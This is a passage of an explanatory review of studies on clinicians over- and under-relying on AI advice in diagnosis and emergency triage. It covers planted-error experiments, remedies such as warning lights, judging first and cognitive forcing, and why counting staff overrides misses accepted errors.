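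These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the whole gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses came from the other half, where it must have been about 29 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors from the same publisher. If only they were misled, then in roughly four out of ten cases with a planted error, they missed a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right.

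It is harder to say how much of this was harm, because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Part of the loss may come from the second group not getting good advice. On the three flawed cases, that group's average score works out to about 62%, against 85% with good advice. If these physicians would have scored 75% alone, the errors lowered their score by 13 points and the missing help explains the other 10. If they would have scored 65% alone, the errors lowered it by only 3.

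The trial also had no untrained group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the trial therefore can't show how much the course helped. Even after 20 hours of training, though, these physicians were not immune to wrong advice.

### Is the machine to blame?

In response to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. The same error in a referral letter or from a colleague might mislead a doctor just as badly. If so, "automation bias" is a poor name for what Qazi and colleagues found.

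A third group of physicians could help distinguish between the two explanations. They would get the same errors in the same words but be told the advice came from a human doctor. If this group lost as much accuracy as the ChatGPT group, the wrong information would be enough to explain the loss. If it lost less, some of the ChatGPT group's loss would come from trusting a machine.

An older experiment had a similar design. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

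Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. Labeling the advice as machine-produced made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought a machine had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it. Among the other physicians, the label's effect was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), so a small difference remains possible.

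Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore probably right about most of the effect, but software still differs from a colleague in ways that matter to patients. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors typically ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may show them an answer before they have formed a view. A flaw in a model can also affect every patient with similar data, while a colleague's mistake tends to affect only one.

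Gaube and colleagues also describe 42% of the internal and emergency physicians as "susceptible" because they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, and as a group they were right in about 38% of such cases. If all of them had been equally easy to mislead, about 39% would still have got both cases wrong by chance. So the experiment offers little support for the idea that a hospital could solve the problem by finding a few gullible doctors.

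### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Wrong advice appeared to have an even larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

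| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that experience helped a good deal, but that even very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years' practice, were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests, as over-triage can.

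The radiologists never read without AI, so the fall from 80% to 20% doesn't measure the damage done by wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. Right suggestions probably account for part of the 80%. Sánchez adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

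In a later eye-tracking study, ten NHS breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. They also made fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Because the same readers did better unaided, this is overreliance in the strict sense. A reassuring acuity level might likewise make a nurse look less closely at a patient, though the study can't show that.

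Readers can miss some cancers in this way and still find more overall with AI support. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same specificity. The eye-tracking researchers deliberately filled their test set with software errors. In the Swedish trial, the software's help outweighed any harm from such errors.

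### Biased predictions and their explanations

Clinicians might notice a model's bad reasoning if they could see how it reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

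The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, which provided a baseline that Qazi's and Dratsch's experiments lacked. Six more cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study.

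About half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model used for its prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which an attentive clinician could in principle have noticed.

| AI prediction | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
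| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

Based on these figures, without heatmaps, one biased prediction cancels the gain from about four standard ones. At that rate, a tool that was biased for more than a fifth of its patients would do more harm than good, even if it helped with all the others.

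Triage software such as TriageGO gives written explanations, which are easier to understand than a heatmap. But even a true explanation can mislead, because it doesn't list the data the model lacked, such as an ECG.

### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. Even in the mammogram experiment, radiologists chose a different category about one time in five when the suggested one was correct.

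*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives a fuller count because clinicians diagnosed each ear image before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

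Clinicians rejected a correct recommendation and ended up wrong in at most 71 cases. They also changed 13 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after the AI contradicted them. Under-reliance may have led to more wrong diagnoses than over-reliance did, but mainly because the AI was usually right, so clinicians had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

When the AI was right and the clinician's first diagnosis was wrong, the clinician rejected the advice and ended up wrong at most 16% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the clinician's first diagnosis was right, the clinician gave up that diagnosis about 30% of the time, though this estimate comes from fewer than 50 cases. In another 33 cases, clinicians gave up a right diagnosis that the AI had agreed with, so some changes of mind had little to do with following advice.

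Professors of otology were the most likely to reject advice that conflicted with their own diagnosis, but when they did, they were right no more often than senior residents. The professors rejected 34% of these recommendations and were right in 11 of 26 cases. Senior residents rejected 16% and were right in 14 of 30. Junior residents rejected 20% and were right in only 8 of 48.

Under-reliance may also explain a result from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave complex written cases to 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who had copied its best answers would have gained far more than two points.

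But the trial didn't measure why the clinicians gained so little. Some may have under-relied on the model by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked it poor questions, like the patients who forgot to mention how suddenly a headache began, and so never received a correct suggestion to dismiss.

### Doctors who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether doctors stop trusting a bad system once they see its results. The participants were working doctors recruited through an online survey platform. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

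The labels did not predict who would benefit, because the treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. At the end, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
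| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the labels look accurate. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30. A doctor who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the doctor would have had to compare treated patients under one label with treated patients under the other. Something similar could happen in triage. A patient at level 2 may get more tests and closer attention than the same patient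 would at level 3, and the extra findings then seem to justify the level.

In the second experiment, the doctors had no such excuse, since about 21 of 30 patients recovered under either label. They still believed that the treatment worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. Their rating of 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many doctors may have ignored how patients fared without treatment. They had left only six or seven of those 30 patients untreated, so they had seen few such cases.

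Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the system was untested. This is a fair defence of the early treatment decisions, but a weaker defence of the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The experiments can't show that the doctors trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since no group got the same labels from a human. An earlier version with internet volunteers produced the same pattern of results, although the researchers did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based. This fits the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The first experiment measured the doctors' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was, and neither predicted how often they gave the treatment.

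### The missing experiment with triage nurses

A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, finds no experiment in which researchers gave triage nurses wrong acuity levels and measured how many they accepted. The comparison of nurses who agreed more or less often with TriageGO can't show this, because nobody varied the advice.

Most research on triage nurses surveys their opinions of AI. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai who had all used the same triage software for at least three months. The nurses could accept or override its recommendation, and they remained responsible for the final triage level. Those who felt they could question the software without being blamed had a better opinion of it.

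Other nurses are wary. One of the 18 whom Mao and colleagues interviewed said of AI that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* (2026) also reports considerable scepticism among the nurses meant to use such systems. Scepticism does not guarantee that nurses will catch the errors. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment also thought less of advice with an AI label, but they still followed it.

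Agreement rates can't replace an experiment. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) cites 76% to 92% agreement between AI recommendations and expert nurses, so the two differ on 8 to 24 of every 100 patients. These figures don't show who was right or what a nurse would have done after seeing the recommendation.

Records from live care can also leave it unclear whether physicians saw the AI's advice. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's recommendations with those of physicians in a virtual urgent care clinic, where the physicians had access to the advice but may not have viewed it. A match could therefore mean that the physician followed the advice or never opened it.

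The experiments with doctors are therefore the best available guide, but triage nurses might do better or worse than they suggest. Nurses might do better because they can see the patient, while a doctor reading a vignette has only the text. They might do worse because they have three to five minutes per case, often with interruptions, while Qazi's physicians had more than 12. Nurses also enter much of the data that the software uses. If a nurse misunderstands the complaint, the software's recommendation may be wrong in the same direction as the nurse's own judgement, and nothing will seem wrong.

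Errors were also unusually common in the experiments, where between a quarter and a half of the AI advice was wrong or came from a biased model. If a department's software is wrong for one patient in 20, fewer patients are exposed to an error. But nurses who have seen a long run of sensible recommendations have less reason to check the next one, so they might miss a larger share of the errors.

Years of using AI could also weaken the judgement a nurse needs to catch its errors. The only direct evidence Sánchez found for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. When experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced detection software and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop.

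Finally, a wrong acuity level is often harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" beside a clear X-ray has a specific reason to object, but many nurses would accept a level 3 for a man with chest pain that might come from his ribs.

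## Can training or interface design reduce overreliance?

Training and interface design can lead people to accept wrong advice less often, but some tested remedies also lead them to accept right advice less often. In the earlier example, a nurse judges 80 of 100 patients correctly alone, and the software judges 90 correctly. A warning so alarming that the nurse ignored the software would end overreliance but double the errors from 10 to 20. To judge a remedy, we need to know how people did with right advice as well as wrong advice.

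### Training and stated accuracy

Training aims to teach clinicians how AI fails, so that they check its advice more carefully. But after 20 hours of it, physicians in Qazi's study were still susceptible to planted errors. More general training in avoiding reasoning errors has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which such training helped mental health professionals diagnose written cases more accurately. In a study by Sherbino, similar training did not reduce medical students' errors.

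Knowing that the software is wrong for one patient in 20 helps a nurse decide how far to trust it in general, but even a well-trained nurse can't tell from that rate whether it is wrong about a particular patient. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They followed the AI more when the researchers told them it was highly accurate and less when they told them it wasn't, although its real accuracy never changed.

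Telling staff how accurate a system is can still correct a false assumption. Vinas and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their experiments trusted useless labels partly because they assumed somebody had validated the system. Hospitals could tell staff how the software performed in tests, or test the staff with deliberately false advice.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), from the same group in Lahore, added a warning about each case. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. As a "nudge", one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical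 rating with a red, orange or green light.

Across all six cases, the physicians who saw the nudge scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, it raised scores in the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. The gain in the flawed cases must have been larger if the nudge also made physicians doubt some of the sound advice.

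The nudge could help less in a hospital, where errors are rarer. If the software were wrong for one patient in 20, a 15-point gain on the wrong recommendations would raise the overall average by less than one point, and a one-point loss on the right recommendations would cancel that gain. The trial shows that the nudge helps when half of the advice is wrong, but not that it would help in ordinary use.

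Whether the light reduces overreliance depends largely on how often it is wrong. According to the trial's registration, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher, and green only if it is 100%. A false green should therefore be rare, because all three models would have to be completely confident in a wrong answer. But an orange light on a wrong answer could also reassure a physician who has learned to look for red.

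For example, suppose software makes 50 wrong recommendations, and nurses catch 20 of them without a warning light. With the light, they catch 60% of the errors it marks red but only 10% of the others, because they check those less carefully. If the light marks 40 of the errors, nurses catch 25. If it marks only 20, they catch 15. At these invented rates, the light has to mark at least 30 of the 50 errors for nurses to catch as many as they would without it.

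The light probably detects planted errors more easily than real ones. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's answers, so GPT-5.1 was checking claims it might never have made. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well rate the mistake as correct, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test gave high confidence ratings to their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed. Before using such a light, a hospital would need to know how often it turns red for the software's own errors.

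### Deciding before seeing the advice

A nurse who sees the AI's recommendation of "level 3" before examining the patient may give too much weight to findings that fit level 3. This is called anchoring. One way to prevent it is to hide the recommendation until the nurse has entered a level.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. The average score was 85% for the group that saw the analysis first, 82% for the group that answered first, and 75% for physicians without AI. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

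On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged the case first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). But the AI was usually right in this trial, scoring 87% alone, so physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show how well judging first protects against wrong advice.

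The trial also showed that physicians can influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such exchanges, the AI's supposedly independent list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, its list matched all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The sample covered only two different cases, but a difference of 14 matches to 1 is too large to be chance.

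A physician who enters a wrong diagnosis into an AI model may get it back as a second opinion and become more confident in it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 published cases, with or without a simulated clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses included the right one, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average.

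The harm varied between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting lost none. In three newer models that the team tested further, saying that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good reasoning.

Triage software can avoid being influenced by the nurse's recommendation by making its own first. TriageGO, for instance, doesn't use the nurse's acuity level as an input, so a hospital could hide its recommendation until the nurse had chosen a level. This is harder with a language model that reads the nurse's notes, because a phrase such as "probably a pulled muscle" reveals the nurse's opinion.

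Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can also leave people reluctant to change their minds. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own judgement. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept a right first answer 85.6% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but corrected a wrong first answer only 10% of the time when the advice was right. They relied on the AI too little, and a design that made them more independent would probably have made this worse.

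### Cognitive forcing

Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. The best-known test of this with AI is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 laypeople photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

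Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. People who saw the advice at once followed 64% of wrong suggestions, and these three forcing designs reduced that to 48%. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for right advice are estimates from the other two rows.

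| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Advice right (for "No AI", the same meals) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped when the advice was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. When the advice was right, forcing may have lowered accuracy by about five points, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed, but that loss could be due to chance. If these estimates hold, forcing lowers overall accuracy whenever the advice is wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and most hospitals would hope to buy software that is wrong much less often than that.

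Kokje and colleagues found a similar trade-off with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When 80 people had to press a key to see its advice on a pair of faces, they did so in 27% of trials. They made more mistakes when the AI was right and perhaps fewer when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. They were also no better at resisting wrong advice once they had asked for it.

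*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports an earlier medical trial of a forcing checklist, without AI, that also had disappointing results. After each of ten written cases, doctors and medical students had to consider whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. They got an average of 2.8 cases right with the checklist and 3.1 without it. About three-quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The checklist added only about 11 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance, and some participants may have clicked through it.

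Users' opinions of a forcing design are a poor guide to whether it works. Doctors who tried the checklist in interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful, but Buçinca's participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preferences might remove the feature that protected patients.

### Explanations and wording

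An explanation helps when a nurse can check it faster than they could check the whole recommendation. If the software recommends level 2 because of a heart rate of 180, and the nurse has just measured 80, the nurse can see at once that someone mistyped the heart rate. But if the vital signs really are normal, an explanation that cites them gives the nurse no reason to question an incorrect recommendation of level 3.

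Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations improved performance, made no difference or increased overreliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Better explanations and confidence signals contributed to this, but three of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmaps recovered only a small part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using biased models.

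Software could also describe the patient's risk without recommending what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk, their decisions stayed unbiased.

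In triage, a flag could show "6% risk of emergency surgery" instead of recommending "level 2". But participants in that experiment avoided bias without help, so a flag that everyone ignored would have produced the same result. To know whether flags are better than recommendations, we would also need to know how much people use flags that are correct.

An AI's voice seems to matter less to patients than its advice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosing themselves responded to an AI in much the same way whether its voice was human-like or mechanical, and they tended to follow its advice whether or not it was accurate. The paper suggests that symptom checkers should ask users why their first guess might be wrong, which would require no hospital staff time.

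### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

People might pay more attention to advice if they saw it less often. The simplest way is to show only confident recommendations. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes this for AI that answers questions about medical images. Clinicians then have fewer suggestions to check, but they get no help with cases where the model's confidence is low, and they still see any recommendations that are confident but wrong.

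Noti and Chen (2022) tried a more ambitious version in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In their experiment, 1,096 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. A separate model, trained on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants, compared each person's estimate with one from an algorithm and showed the algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate.

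The system showed advice for 37% of defendants and correctly chose whether to show it 74% of the time. Estimates by participants using the system were off by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for people who always saw the advice after making their own estimate and 44 for people who never saw it. Participants using the system accepted 74% of the advice they saw, while those who always saw advice accepted 31%. Selective advice therefore made people more receptive, partly because they seldom saw advice they didn't need.

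However, participants with selective advice missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms (51%, against 42% for those who always saw the advice), though they raised fewer false alarms (23% against 38%). In triage, the equivalent would be less over-triage but more under-triage, which could be worse overall even if average accuracy improved. A hospital would have to train such a system to penalize missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms.

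Nurses could also come to treat the absence of advice as approval. Suppose a nurse enters level 3 for the man with chest pain, and the software shows nothing because it has also wrongly assigned level 3. If it usually shows advice when its level differs from the nurse's, the nurse has reason to feel more confident in the wrong level.

### What an extra minute costs

If a remedy adds one minute per patient and 200 patients arrive each day, it takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of nursing time a day. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who made their own judgment first took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. When six participants who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the difference was 92 seconds, which would add just over five hours for 200 patients.

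The delay is worst at busy times. A nurse who spends four minutes on each patient can triage 15 an hour, but one who spends five can triage only 12. If 14 patients arrive every hour, the first nurse keeps up, while the second falls behind by two patients an hour. After four hours, eight people are waiting for triage, and the next to arrive will wait 40 minutes before anyone judges how urgent the case is. An extra check on every patient could therefore delay care for the emergencies it is meant to catch.

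The benefit may be small by comparison. If the software is wrong for one patient in 20, it makes 10 errors a day. If the extra minute raises the share of errors that nurses correct by 19 percentage points, as forcing did in Buçinca's experiment, they would correct about two more errors a day, and each would take more than an hour and a half of nursing time. That time is worthwhile if one of the errors is a missed heart attack, but not if both are sprained ankles assigned level 4 instead of 5.

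In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists asked about remedies for anchoring also saw time as the main obstacle. But judging first may add much less than a minute to triage, because nurses already have to choose a level. The physicians in Everett's study spent more than ten minutes on each case, and judging first added about 9%. The same proportion of a four-minute triage is about 20 seconds, or a little over an hour a day for 200 patients.

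A department could also reserve the longer checks for patients whom a triage error could harm most, such as anyone with chest pain whom the software puts at level 3 or below. If that were one patient in ten, an extra minute each would take 20 minutes a day. Nurses would still have to catch errors for the other 90% of patients without the extra check.

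## Why can a system that counts only overrides miss its own errors?

The easiest way for a hospital to monitor triage software is to count how often staff override it. The electronic record already holds the level the software recommended and the level the nurse chose, so counting overrides takes almost no effort. In *Implementing AI Triage in Your ED*, the software vendor Sully.ai advises hospital leaders to track disagreement between nurses and the AI as one of their "most valuable quality metrics".

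If a hospital identifies errors only by counting overrides, it will miss every error that staff accepted. A nurse who accepts a wrong triage level leaves a record that looks like any other agreement. Experiments with patients and doctors suggest that people accept a lot of wrong advice. The hospital will therefore miss the largest share of errors where its staff rely on the software too much.

Few hospitals depend on overrides alone, since they also receive complaints and incident reports. But nurses can report only the mistakes they notice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, so a nurse who has relied too much on the software usually won't know there is anything to report.

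Counting only overrides can also miss errors that don't come from overreliance. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that a clinician and a model who agree may both be wrong. They cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than unrelated failures would explain, probably because some inputs are hard for any program. Similarly, a nurse and the software may both miss a heart attack that feels like indigestion, even if neither has influenced the other.

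### The override formula

Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations are wrong. A nurse overrides a wrong recommendation with probability d and a right one with probability f. Then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here nurses override wrong advice at a rate of e × d and right advice at a rate of (1 − e) × f. They accept wrong advice at a rate of e × (1 − d), which the override rate does not include.

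The table compares two invented departments, one with fairly good software and vigilant nurses, and another with worse software and nurses who trust it more.

| Per 1,000 patients | Vigilant department | Trusting department |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate (e) | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a nurse overrides wrong advice (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a nurse overrides right advice (f) | 2% | 2.25% |
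| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 200 |
| Overrides of wrong advice | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides of right advice | 18 | 18 |
| All overrides | 78 | 78 |
| Accepted errors | 40 | 140 |

Both departments record 78 overrides, although the trusting department accepted 100 more errors. Reviewing every override would not tell them apart, because even an infallible expert panel would find 60 of the 78 justified in each department. The extra errors are all among the 922 patients whose recommendations nobody overrode.

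More data wouldn't help either. After a million patients, each hospital would know precisely that its nurses make justified overrides for 6% of patients. But that 6% is e × d, and the hospital can't work out e without knowing d. The software is wrong for 10% of patients if nurses catch 60% of its errors, and for 30% if they catch 20%. Both values of d are plausible, because clinicians in the experiments reached the right diagnosis in about 20% to 60% of cases when the AI was wrong or biased.

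Some hospitals also ask nurses why they changed a level. Niagara Health's *Triage and eCTAS*, a set of instructions for nurses at a Canadian hospital group, says that the software calculates a score and prompts for a reason if the nurse picks a different one. Reviewers can learn more from these reasons about the 78 patients with an override, but nothing about the other 922. The extra step may also discourage busy nurses from overriding.

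### When the record improves and care gets worse

The two columns of the table could also describe the same department in different years. If an update doubled the software's error rate while nurses grew used to accepting its advice, the number of overrides could stay at 78.

The record can even look better while care gets worse. Suppose the vigilant department keeps the same software, but its nurses come to trust it and override both right and wrong advice half as often. Overrides fall from 78 to 39 per 1,000 patients, and accepted errors rise from 40 to 70. If every justified override leads to the correct level, the number of patients with a wrong final level rises from 58 to 79. A manager who sees only the overrides could easily conclude that the software has improved.

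Growing trust can also be good for patients. If the nurses stopped overriding correct advice but caught as many errors as before, overrides would fall from 78 to 60, and 18 more patients would get the correct level. So a fall in overrides can mean that nurses are catching fewer errors or that they are overriding correct advice less often.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans from a large US hospital system. The patients had a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospitals introduced software that flags scans with a possible clot. Radiologists rejected about 30% of these flags in the first year but 12% by the second. The researchers say the drop could reflect either learning or automation bias.

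The same record can fit both explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of every 100 flags are false. If radiologists at first reject those 12 and another 18 that mark real clots, and later reject only the 12, they have learned to use the software well, and 18 more patients get the treatment they need. Now suppose 30 of every 100 flags are false. If radiologists at first reject all 30 and later reject only 12, they have become too trusting, and 18 people without a clot may get blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. In both cases, the hospital records 30 rejections per 100 flags at first and 12 later.

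The death rate among scanned patients changed little after the software arrived. This is only mildly reassuring, because radiologists found a clot in about one scan in ten, so most of these patients' chances of survival did not depend on a correct reading of the scan.

The rate of disagreement doesn't show how carefully people checked the advice. The software recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered a flag. Radiologists who checked the image for about 8% of flags accepted 81% of flags, as did those who checked it for 45%. Radiologists in between accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the software, while those who often looked were examining its findings critically. A hospital that tracked only rejections could not have distinguished these two groups.

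### Missed alerts

Some software recommends a level for every patient, but other software only raises an alert when it detects danger. If alert-only software misses a patient in danger, the nurse has no recommendation to override.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software raises an alert for 30 of them and for 70 other patients, and nurses dismiss 60 of the 100 alerts. Staff complain about false alarms, so the developer makes the software less sensitive. It now raises an alert for 15 patients with sepsis and 30 without, and nurses dismiss 25 of the 45 alerts. Dismissals have fallen by more than half, but the software now misses 35 patients with sepsis instead of 20.

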